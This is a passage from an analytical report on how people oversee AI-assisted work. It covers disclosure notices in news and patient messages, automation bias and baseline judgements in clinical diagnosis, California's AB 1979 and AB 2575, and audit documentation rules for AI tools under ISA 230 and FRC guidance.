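The one-line notice did not measurably reduce trust. The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles and seemed to make people less likely to subscribe, though the difference in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance across all sessions. A newspaper might conclude that it should disclose as little as possible. The third row of the table matters more for an overseer, because a notice that makes people check the source serves its purpose even if they trust the article less.

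That row is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so part of the increase may have come from readers getting used to the tokens, and some readers spent one only because they had reached the last article. When the researchers asked why people had checked, 22 of the 34 whose answers they analysed mentioned interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust.

More detail also didn't lead readers to check the articles that most needed it. With the detailed notice, readers checked the source of 64% of the political articles that AI had only lightly edited and 44% of those it had largely written (the second figure is inferred from the overall results). Each percentage is based on only 36 decisions, so the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that readers used the detail to decide which articles to check. The detailed notice also combined a list of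 tasks with an assurance of human review and a contact address, so the results don't show which part readers responded to.

At the end of the study, the researchers showed all 34 readers both kinds of notice. Of these, 22 preferred the longer one, although the readers who had seen it above their articles were the least willing to subscribe. Among the 11 who preferred one line, eight suggested adding a way to get more information, such as a link. A link would suit patients too. A clinic could put one line at the top of a message and link it to a short account of what the AI drafted, which records it used and who checked the result.

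### When the same notice keeps appearing

AB 3030 requires the notice at the beginning of each covered letter or email, even if the patient has already received many. Someone with diabetes might see it every week. Disclosure fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing the same notice many times. It could affect editors and judges as well as patients.

The most direct evidence comes from the news experiment, in which six of the 40 participants (15%) told the interviewers that they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session. The notice stood at the top of every article in the last two sessions, and the researchers had instructed everyone to read it. Prajod and colleagues excluded these six from the analysis, so their results describe only people who noticed it. The share who miss a notice is likely to be higher outside a laboratory.

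That is evidence of inattention, which is not quite the same as fatigue. Each participant saw eight notices in under an hour. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would need evidence that attention fell from the first notice to the eighth or, better, over weeks of ordinary reading. They could test this cheaply in a patient portal by occasionally changing the contact instructions in the notice and counting how many patients followed the new ones.

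*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), a position paper, warns that readers who routinely scroll past a detailed notice may take its presence as proof that the publisher is being open, and trust the text more without having learned anything about it. The paper describes this outcome as worse than inattention, but presents it as a risk rather than a finding. The Canadian immigration refusal shows how this could happen. The letter's notice assured the applicant that an officer had verified all the generated content, which included a job she had never done.

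Other arguments about fatigue rely on comparisons with older kinds of notice. Some participants in the news experiment likened the detailed notice to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. The comparison is fair for patients and newspaper readers, but a cookie notice blocks the page a reader wants, so she has a reason to dismiss it quickly. An AI notice at the top of a message doesn't block anything, which makes it less irritating and even easier to ignore. Browser security warnings also interrupt people, but they usually offer a safe choice, such as leaving the site. A patient who reads that AI wrote her message has no equally obvious next step.

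Drug alerts are a better comparison for professional overseers. Prescribing software warns doctors about interactions and allergies, and hospitals have long worried that doctors who see many irrelevant alerts start to dismiss the important ones, despite their training and duty to pay attention. Professionals have even less reason to keep reading a standard AI notice, because it is identical on harmless and dangerous messages, while a drug alert at least identifies a particular danger in a particular prescription.

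An overseer who is paid to read has some advantages over a patient. An editor can question the author, and a tribunal can demand a document. But being paid to read did not protect the doctors in the simulation, who read AI drafts in a task much like their daily work and still let most of the errors through. An overseer's attention probably depends more on what she learned from the first fifty notices than on her sense of duty. Most declarations at BMJ are about improving the writing, so an editor there will soon expect the next one to be about grammar, and may skim a declaration that a chatbot interpreted the results.

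The remedy is to make notices rarer and more varied. If a journal or court exempts help with spelling and grammar, the remaining notices are more likely to deserve attention. A notice that changes with the case gives people a reason to read it each time. If the message to the woman with the dizziness began, "AI drafted this from your last two visits. Tell us if it has missed anything," she would know that the draft might not account for her fainting, and she could report it.

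### Advisers who disclose

A reader who sees every notice must still decide how much less to rely on the text. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that people do this badly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally didn't discount advice from biased advisers as much as they should have, even when the advisers disclosed the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Some advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and they also had a strategic reason to exaggerate more, to make up for the discount they expected.

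Suppose an adviser who earns more when her client overpays would normally overstate the value of a house by $10,000. After disclosing her interest, she overstates it by $20,000. The client takes $5,000 off, so he overestimates the value by $15,000 and is worse off than if she had not disclosed it. The numbers are invented, but both parts of the finding matter, because disclosure hurts the client only when the adviser's added exaggeration is larger than his discount. If he had taken off $15,000, he would have overestimated by only $5,000, and disclosure would have helped him.

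The same team examined these mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Two studies looked at how disclosure leads advisers to give more biased advice, and a third confirmed that disclosure backfires when the people receiving the advice discount it too little. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy extended the research to advisers with reputations to protect. These advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

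Only part of this carries over to AI. A doctor gains nothing when a draft is wrong, so she has no reason to exaggerate its advice to offset a patient's caution. The feeling of moral freedom could carry over more easily, because a doctor who knows the patient will see an AI notice may feel she has given fair warning and read the draft less closely. AB 3030 largely avoids this for individual doctors, because a message that a doctor has reviewed doesn't need a notice. But under this law, a clinic may send clinical advice that no professional has read, provided it includes the notice.

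The advisers in the 2005 experiments also couldn't give up the payment that created their conflict, whereas a doctor can discard the AI draft. Having to disclose it might persuade her to write the reply herself. A version of the doctors' simulation could test which effect is stronger. Researchers would tell a random half of the doctors that every message would carry an AI notice, then compare how many errors each half let through and how many drafts each half discarded.

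In the fourth study of the 2011 paper, people discounted biased advice better when Cain and colleagues showed them unbiased advice at the same time and explicitly contrasted the two. A warning alone leaves the reader to guess how far off the advice might be, but with a second opinion beside it she can see the difference. Patients rarely have a second opinion, but an overseer could have one if the doctor had noted her own answer to the dizzy patient before opening the draft.

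## Clinical decisions: comparing the doctor's view before and after the AI's advice

In 2023, 65% of American hospitals used software that makes predictions about patients, such as who is likely to get worse, according to survey data in the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), an analysis of a bill on medical AI. Other systems suggest a diagnosis or a dose. A medical board or a hospital's safety team may need to know whether a doctor assessed such advice or simply accepted it. When AI drafts a message to a patient, an overseer can compare the draft with what the doctor sent, but a diagnosis may be a single word that looks the same whether it came first from the doctor or the AI.

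Researchers get around this by recording the doctor's opinion twice, once before she sees the AI's advice and once after.

### Automation bias and the chart note

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in people using medical software. The review suggests that chatbots may make the bias worse because fluent text can sound more certain than it should, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

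Suppose a radiologist sees a small spot on a scan of a patient's lung. The AI rates the spot as probably cancer, the radiologist orders a biopsy, and the patient's chart says "AI-assisted". That entry doesn't show how the rating affected her decision. She may have decided on the biopsy before she saw the rating. The rating may have made her look again and notice an irregular edge she had missed. Or she may have thought the spot harmless and deferred to the AI without looking again, which would be automation bias.

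Adding the AI's rating to the chart would show that she and the AI agreed, but not whether the AI had influenced her. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the agreement would probably have occurred without the AI.

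### Weight of advice

In a typical before-and-after experiment, the doctor examines the case and records her initial judgement. She then sees the AI's advice and records her final judgement. If the researchers know the right answer, perhaps from a biopsy, they can count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

When the judgements are numbers, a measure called weight of advice expresses how far the doctor moved:

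weight of advice = (final − baseline) ÷ (advice − baseline)

Suppose the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 30%, the AI's estimate is 80%, and she settles on 70%. She has moved 40 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if she and the AI agreed from the start, and unreliable if they nearly agreed. If she starts at 78%, the AI's estimate is 80%, and she ends at 82%, the weight is 2, though she has hardly changed her mind.

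A high weight in one case, such as 0.8, doesn't show whether the radiologist looked again and found the irregular edge or just took the AI's word for it. She could also be right to change her view a lot if the AI had compared the scan with an older one that she hadn't opened. A low weight may reflect careful disagreement or stubbornness. It is more useful for an overseer to check, over many cases, whether the doctor gives less weight to the AI's advice when it is wrong.

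This measure works well for doses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated ward prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information, so an overseer who saw only the final dose couldn't have worked out how much the AI's advice had changed it.

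### A hundred diagnoses

Many diagnoses are yes-or-no choices, so the doctor either switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own. Suppose that in 100 such cases the doctor alone would be right 80 times and the AI 85 times.

| | AI right (85 cases) | AI wrong (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 15 | 5 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 12 | 4 |
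| Doctor right at the end | 82 | 6 |

After seeing the AI's advice, the doctor corrects 12 of her mistakes and abandons four correct answers, so she ends up right in 88 cases. That is better than either she or the AI would have done alone, and her hospital should keep the system. But a human check is supposed to protect the patient when the doctor is right and the AI is wrong, and in those cases she switches to the AI's answer four times out of ten.

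A tool-level note would be the same in all 100 cases. An overseer who knew the AI's answer, the doctor's final answer and the correct answer would see only that she had agreed with the AI in nine of its 15 errors. Her baseline answers show that she would have made five of those errors anyway and that the AI's advice changed her answer in the other four.

The example also shows why published rates of automation bias are hard to compare. The four lost answers are 4% of all cases but 40% of those in which the doctor had a correct answer to lose. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong advice overturned correct first evaluations at a rate of 7%. The AI still improved their performance overall. *Stuck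 on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to be a fuller account of the same experiment, cites rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. To judge from the 7% rate how well the experts resisted wrong advice, a reader would need to know how often the advice was wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

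The doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also chose the correct diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on those was about 28 points.

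The result is worrying because the doctors knew how AI goes wrong and were free to ignore its advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it compared bad advice with good advice. Part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. The trial could have separated the two if the doctors had recorded their own judgement of each case before seeing the AI's advice.

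*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* recorded baselines by having dermatologists each classify 24 cases without help and then again with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%, but overall accuracy only went from 63% to 65%. A hospital that looked only at those totals would conclude that the AI made little difference.

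Older radiology studies found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in three cases out of ten, so these results can't be applied directly to practice. They do suggest that experience gives partial protection. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, also found some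 evidence that experts are less likely to follow incorrect advice.

Doctors can also get help in spotting bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light that rated each recommendation using three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Unlike a standard notice, the traffic light changed from case to case. But it is also AI advice, and if the three models make the same mistake, it will show green beside a wrong diagnosis.

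### When doctors reject good advice

Recording a doctor's view before the AI's advice can also show when doctors reject advice they should have followed. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. When they disagreed with the AI at first and then rejected its recommendation, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time, so deferring to the AI more often would have helped their patients.

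The 46 lost diagnoses also show why an overseer needs the AI's output as well as the clinician's first and final answers. In 33 of them, the clinician abandoned a correct first answer that the AI had agreed with. Following the AI's recommendation can explain at most the other 13. Someone who compared only the clinician's two answers would have blamed the AI for all 46.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar pattern for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis.

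A rule that made doctors commit to a view before seeing the AI's advice could make this worse. People tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they consider (anchoring), and a doctor who has typed "harmless" may be reluctant to take it back. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, compared doctors who used AI as a first opinion with doctors who used it as a second opinion. Doctors without AI scored 75% overall, while those who used it second scored 82% and those who used it first scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who used the AI first did 8.9% better.

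That single result comes from one part of the test and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, recording a baseline in every case would reduce the AI's benefit to patients. Showing the AI's answer first is also risky, because doctors can anchor on that instead, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did.

### Time and token baselines

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who studies how radiologists use AI, acknowledged in an interview with the managed care journal AJMC (2026) that reading a scan twice takes longer. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, because the pathologists relied more heavily on the wrong advice. A hospital that required baselines without allowing more time per case could therefore increase the bias it wanted to measure.

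A busy doctor may also enter a token baseline to satisfy the rule. Suppose the radiologist really thinks the chance of cancer is 70% but types 50% because it is quick and noncommittal. The AI's estimate is 80%, and she settles on 72%. Her true weight of advice is 0.2, but the weight calculated from the record is 0.73, which overstates how much the AI influenced her.

Software can prevent some of this by hiding the AI's output until the doctor has saved a baseline, and by recording the time. A hospital could then look for doctors who always enter 50%, or who take two seconds over a scan. It would also need to check that the AI's assessment doesn't reach the doctor another way. For example, if the system moves suspicious scans to the top of her list, she can tell which ones it flagged before she opens them. And when an AI makes suggestions throughout a consultation, or summarises the patient's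 history beforehand, the doctor may never form a view independent of it.

### How jurors treat a doctor who disagreed

Doctors may also worry about creating evidence that a patient's lawyer could use. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public judges radiologists who disagree with AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the bleeding, and whether jurors learned how often it made errors.

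*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the team's second experiment on the same imaginary bleed, with 282 people. The AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist had concluded that there was no bleeding. Some jurors read that she had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, while others read that she had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it.

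| What jurors read about the missed bleed | Share siding with the patient | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | First |
| AI also missed it | 50% | First |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% | First |
| AI found it | Nearly 75% | First |
| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% | Second |
| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 52.9% | Second |

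A radiologist who overrules the AI and is wrong is in a worse legal position than if she had not used AI. If she overrules it and is right, her patient is not harmed and no jury hears about it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

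In the second experiment, a baseline reading, made before the radiologist saw the AI's flag, removed most of the penalty, but it isn't clear why. Jurors may have valued her independent opinion, or they may have been rewarding the extra effort of reading the scan twice. A group told that she had read the scan twice with the flag visible both times would have separated the two explanations. The jurors also read short summaries and didn't discuss the case with anyone, so a real trial could turn out differently.

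In both experiments, the radiologist who disagreed with the AI kept her own view. But a baseline could do great damage to a doctor who was right at first and then deferred to a mistaken AI, because it would be written evidence that she had suspected the bleeding. The doctor in the 100-case example makes 12 final errors. In three, she kept her own view against a correct AI, and the baseline might protect her as it did in the experiment. In four, she abandoned a correct view, and the baseline would probably hurt her. In the other five, she and the AI were both wrong from the start, and the baseline would show that the AI hadn't misled her.

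### What California's new law asks for

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1979, the law on independent judgment that will apply to clinics from January 2027. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps so that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise" such judgment. They also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical task that legally requires a licence.

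According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version from April demanded more, requiring professionals to actually exercise independent judgment when they approved a decision based on AI output and barring clinical decisions based solely on that output. The analysis cited a 2023 experiment in support, in which clinicians diagnosed chest conditions from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 76% to 78% with a good AI model, and 62% with a systematically biased one. Explanations of how the model had reached its answer didn't solve the problem.

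A coalition that included the health care company Kaiser Permanente and the records software company Epic opposed the April version, partly because clinics would have to create new audit and documentation processes to demonstrate independent judgment. The complaint was fair about the cost, but an overseer would need such processes to check whether doctors had exercised that judgment. The final wording requires a clinic to protect a doctor's ability to judge independently, which she can keep without ever using. An override button and a written policy allowing her to use it might be enough. The law doesn't define "reasonable steps" or require any record of what the doctor thought before she saw the AI's output.

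A second bill, AB 2575, began as an unusual disclosure rule, under which clinics would inform doctors. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) says the March version required a clinic to give anyone using an AI tool information including its developer, the intended patients, the data that went into it, its known risks and its performance. The clinic would also have had to notify doctors that they could override the tool. It would have had to provide all this when they used the tool, with enough time to consider it, and link the information to the patient's health record.

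Some of the disclosures in the bill could have reduced undue influence. The doctors in the traffic-light trial did better when they had information about the AI's accuracy, although the most specific help they got was a rating of each recommendation, which the bill did not require. Disclosure fatigue would soon have led doctors to ignore a long description of training data that appeared every time. The link in the health record would have given an overseer detailed tool-level disclosure, but it would not have shown whether the doctor had followed the advice.

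The bill still included a written notice in late April, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), but legislators later removed it. The version they passed on 31 August, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), had two main parts. An employer could not punish a health worker solely for overriding or relying on an AI system's output. A company that developed or deployed a system also could not escape liability by arguing that the doctor's failure to override it had broken the chain of responsibility.

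The governor vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he rejected two of nine union-backed bills, including this one. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that he objected to making the Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, decide questions about clinical standards. To avoid this, the bill stated that the commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed that it had disciplined a nurse for poor care rather than for overriding the AI, the commissioner would have had to form some view of the care. The veto message did not discuss the bill's liability provision.

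Both parts of the vetoed bill would have made it safer for doctors to record honest baselines. Without the bill, a doctor whose baselines show that she often overrules the AI has no new protection if her employer objects. If she defers to a faulty system, the company that sold it can still try to blame her, and a baseline showing that her first view was correct would help the company's case.

No law or medical regulator appears to require doctors to record a baseline before they see AI advice.

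### Recording a sample

A hospital could learn a good deal by recording a baseline in only a sample of cases. Its software could select one case in 20 at random and hide the AI's output until the doctor had entered her own view. A radiologist who reads 2,000 scans a year would then enter about 100 baselines, which would add little to her work. Any harm from anchoring on a first opinion would also be small, because most cases would proceed as usual.

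The hospital could learn very little about one doctor from her sample. If her results matched the earlier example, she would be right and the AI wrong in only ten of the 100 cases. If she gave way in four of those ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. Forty radiologists would provide about 400 such cases, enough to estimate the department's rate to within about five percentage points. The hospital could then compare AI systems, or test whether a traffic light or a longer appointment led doctors to abandon fewer correct views. If it promised not to use the figures against individuals, doctors would have less reason to enter token baselines.

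The hospital would also need to find out which diagnoses were correct, which is harder than recording baselines. When the AI and the doctor both suspect cancer, a biopsy shows whether they are right. But when the AI wrongly clears a patient and the doctor defers to it, nobody orders a biopsy, and the mistake may not be discovered for years. To find these cases, the hospital would have to follow up some patients whom both had cleared, or ask a second radiologist to read their scans without the AI.

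A random sample would rarely help a patient who complains about a particular diagnosis, because 19 out of 20 diagnoses would have no baseline. For a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to give a stroke patient a drug that could worsen bleeding in the brain, a hospital could require a baseline every time, as long as entering it took seconds and didn't delay treatment.

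## Audit files: a record that another auditor could follow

Auditors, unlike doctors, must keep a record that lets another auditor follow how they reached their conclusions. An auditor examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether they are reliable. The opinion is public, but the working papers behind it go into an audit file, which inspectors can open but ordinary investors can't.

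### The experienced-auditor test

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, publishes the UK version of ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) requires enough documentation for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it found, and which significant judgements led to its conclusions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, sets nearly the same test in *AS 1215*.

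Both standards require the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. A spoken explanation alone can't fill a gap in the file. American auditors have 14 days after issuing their report to complete the file, and British auditors have 60. After that, they may not delete anything during the retention period, which is seven years in the United States.

The people who read an audit file know what to look for, unlike most people who see a published notice. PCAOB inspectors select parts of an audit, read the working papers for those parts, and interview the people who did the work.

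But the test is whether another auditor can follow the reasoning, not who thought of it. Suppose a retailer values its shops at £40 million, based on a forecast of rising sales. The auditor asks a chatbot whether the forecast is reasonable and gets the argument that it matches the industry's recent growth. She checks the growth figures, finds the argument convincing and sets it out in a memo. She hasn't considered that the leases on the two busiest shops end next year, and the chatbot's answer didn't mention it. An experienced auditor could still follow every step of the memo, which would look the same if the first auditor had thought of the argument herself.

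ISA 230 also lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. The auditor could therefore omit the chatbot's draft of the memo, and any note of what she thought about the forecast before she asked the chatbot, which would be her baseline judgement. California police, by contrast, must keep the AI's first draft of a report. ISA 230's exemption made sense when both the drafts and the notes were the auditor's own work.

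AS 1215 requires the audit file to include information the auditor has identified that contradicts her final view on a significant issue. If the chatbot's output had included a warning about the leases and she had overruled it, the warning would arguably have to stay on file. The output didn't mention the leases, so there is no warning to keep.

### What the firm records and what the team records

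The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025), which gives guidance on documenting AI tools, divides the record between the firm's central files and the file for each audit.

| Topic | Firm's central record | File for each audit |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Its purpose, design and development | A brief description and the version used |
| Suitability | The criteria for using it | How this audit met them |
| Reliability | Tests, governance and approved versions | Evidence of approval, unless it covers every audit |
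| Use | Training and guidance, including on automation bias | The data or prompts entered, and any changes to the settings |
| Results | How users can understand the outputs | How the team used the outputs |

The division is sensible because a firm that uses one tool on 500 audits shouldn't have to file the test results 500 times. If a version proves faulty, the firm can use the version number to trace the affected audits. The FRC expects more detail on the audit file when a tool or its use is unusual.

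For tools that perform audit procedures, this comes close to prompt-level disclosure. The guidance calls for the prompts and an account of how the team used the answers, but not explicitly for a copy of the answers. An inspector therefore might not know what the tool replied, which is also a problem with journals that ask only for prompts.

Repeated runs create another gap in the record. The FRC leaves it to the team's professional judgement whether to document each run or only the last. Suppose a tool flags 40 payments as suspicious, so the auditor changes the settings and it flags 25, then changes them again and it flags 12. She may have had a good reason, such as removing ordinary payroll entries, or she may have been short of time. An inspector who sees only the last run can't tell which, but one line about each earlier run would probably be enough to prompt the inspector to ask why she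 changed the settings.

The FRC also warns, in non-binding guidance, that too much documentation takes time away from work that would do more for the quality of the audit. In one of its examples, an AI tool researches a company's business environment, and less documentation is enough if the team checks everything the tool reports against the cited sources. Those checks would catch an invented competitor but not a real one that the tool had left out.

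### When a drafting tool does the reasoning

The guidance is less strict about tools that don't perform audit procedures, such as those that write first drafts of working papers, look for gaps in finished work or answer questions about the firm's methods. A team may not need to record their use, provided an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without that information.

The retailer's auditor used a chatbot that drafted a memo and also supplied its argument. She might put the chatbot in this group because it did the drafting, but whether she has to document it shouldn't depend on whether the firm calls it a drafting tool.

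The FRC's later *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, offers a better way to describe what the chatbot did. It names six main roles that a language model can play, and one model may play several at once. *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026), from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, calls the guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The last column of this table, which does not come from the FRC, suggests what an inspector would need to assess the model's influence.

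| Role | What the model does | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Finds information | The sources it searched, not just those it cited |
| Reasoner | Draws conclusions | Its argument, and the auditor's own view |
| Writer | Produces text | Usually only the final text |
| Summariser | Shortens text | The summary and the original |
| Critic | Reviews work, including another model's | Its criticisms, and how the team responded |
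| Orchestrator | Plans and coordinates the steps | The plan, and who approved it |

These roles would make good labels for the file, although the FRC proposes them only to help firms think about risk. "Chatbot used as reasoner and writer" is a short task-level disclosure that would give the retailer's inspector a reason to ask about the forecast.

The guidance also distinguishes three risks, which an inspector would have to look for in different places. One is that the output may be deficient because it contains inventions, omissions, distortions, poor reasoning or contradictions. Comparing the output with the source documents can reveal these faults. Another is that an auditor may misuse a sound output. In the FRC's example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts. To detect this, an inspector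 would have to compare the tool's output with the auditor's conclusions.

The remaining risk is that the firm's methodology doesn't comply with auditing standards, even if the tool works and the auditor follows instructions. For example, a tool may examine every transaction but provide weaker evidence about each one than traditional sample testing would. If the firm overestimates how much that evidence proves, every team that follows its method will make the same mistake, and the inspector will find the cause in the firm's central records.

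Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output by designing the system well, testing and certifying it before use, training staff and limiting how they use it, and having people review its work. The FRC lets firms balance these measures against one another, so a tool that did well in testing may need less review. An inspector who finds a brief review recorded in an audit file would therefore need the test results to judge whether it was reasonable or careless.

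### A contract that the tool missed

One of the FRC's illustrative examples shows how much an inspector could reconstruct. In it, a firm checking that a company has recorded its revenue correctly uses AI to choose which sales contracts to examine. A language model looks for signs of risk in each contract, such as a right to a refund or a payment that depends on a later event. Software converts these signs into a score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

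The auditor records in the file that the team used an AI tool and explains why it was suitable. She also lists the selected contracts, the signs of risk in each and the tests she performed. The firm keeps the rest of the documentation about the tool centrally.

Suppose the company has 400 contracts. A refund right and a conditional payment score 30 points each, and the threshold for the sample is 50. Contract A has both, so it scores 60 and goes into the sample. Contract B also has both, but it describes the refund as "a credit for unused months". The model doesn't classify this as a refund, so the contract scores 30 and nobody tests it.

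An inspector can reconstruct almost everything about contract A, including why the tool selected it, what the auditor did and what she found, and could repeat the tests. But contract B isn't on the list. The tool records whether each unambiguous sign is present in every contract, but the FRC's example doesn't require the auditor to file those results for contracts the tool didn't select.

With the full set of scores, the inspector could look for mistakes. Suppose the tool selected 60 contracts and wrongly passed over 17 of the other 340. If the inspector read 20 of those 340 at random, she would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake. She could do better by choosing contracts that were one sign of risk short of the threshold, as contract B was.

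The firm in the example requires the auditor only to consider whether the tool's output as a whole fits her understanding of the company, and to stay alert while testing for signs that the other contracts are riskier than expected. She wasn't expected to catch the mistake by checking each contract. The firm relies mainly on its tests of the tool, which include contracts with different terminology. This can be a reasonable approach, because an auditor who chose a sample without AI would miss risky contracts too. But the audit file alone can't show how often the tool misses a refund clause. An inspector would also need the firm's test results, and would have to consider whether this company's contracts resemble the ones in the tests.

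### Evidence that a person checked

In the FRC's other example, the auditor has to do more. A tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and highlights the parts most likely to matter. The firm considered whether a more complex tool might let auditors skip the minutes, but decided it couldn't be confident enough in current models, so auditors must read the minutes themselves to check that the summary is complete and accurate.

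The file records that the auditor used the tool to focus her review, how its output affected her further work, and what she concluded about the minutes. The example doesn't call for a copy of the summary or evidence that she read the minutes in full. ISA 230 requires a record of who reviewed the audit work, when, and how thoroughly, but that rule concerns auditors reviewing their colleagues' work and doesn't require evidence of review on every working paper.

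Like the asylum caseworkers, the auditor might read every page and still be guided by the summary. A good way to reduce this danger, suggested by the FRC, is for a reviewer to form an independent view and compare the tool's output with it. For example, she could identify the main risks in a company's accounts herself and then check the AI's list against her own. If she wrote her list before opening the AI's, and kept it, the file would contain a baseline judgement.

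The guidance doesn't specify that order or require her to keep the list, and under ISA 230 she could discard it as preliminary thinking. Firms could change this without delaying audits much, since an audit takes much longer than reading a scan and the list would take ten minutes to write.

A file can also show independent thinking by recording what an auditor did after receiving an AI tool's output. In an example from the 2025 guidance, a tool flags some entries in a retailer's accounts because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the amounts are correct. It then realises that the similar entries the tool did not flag may be the odd ones, so it looks beyond the tool's list and finds that those entries have the wrong descriptions, though the transactions are genuine. The team documents why it concluded that none of the entries was fraudulent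 and why it believes the problem goes no further.

### Agents that take hundreds of steps

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses some of them itself. Suppose an audit firm asks an agent whether a manufacturer's customers will pay the £30 million they owe. The agent takes 600 steps to plan the work, collect invoices and bank records, match payments, read emails about disputes, calculate likely losses and draft a conclusion. An inspector would learn almost nothing about this work from the agent's name, and the full log might be too long for anyone to read.

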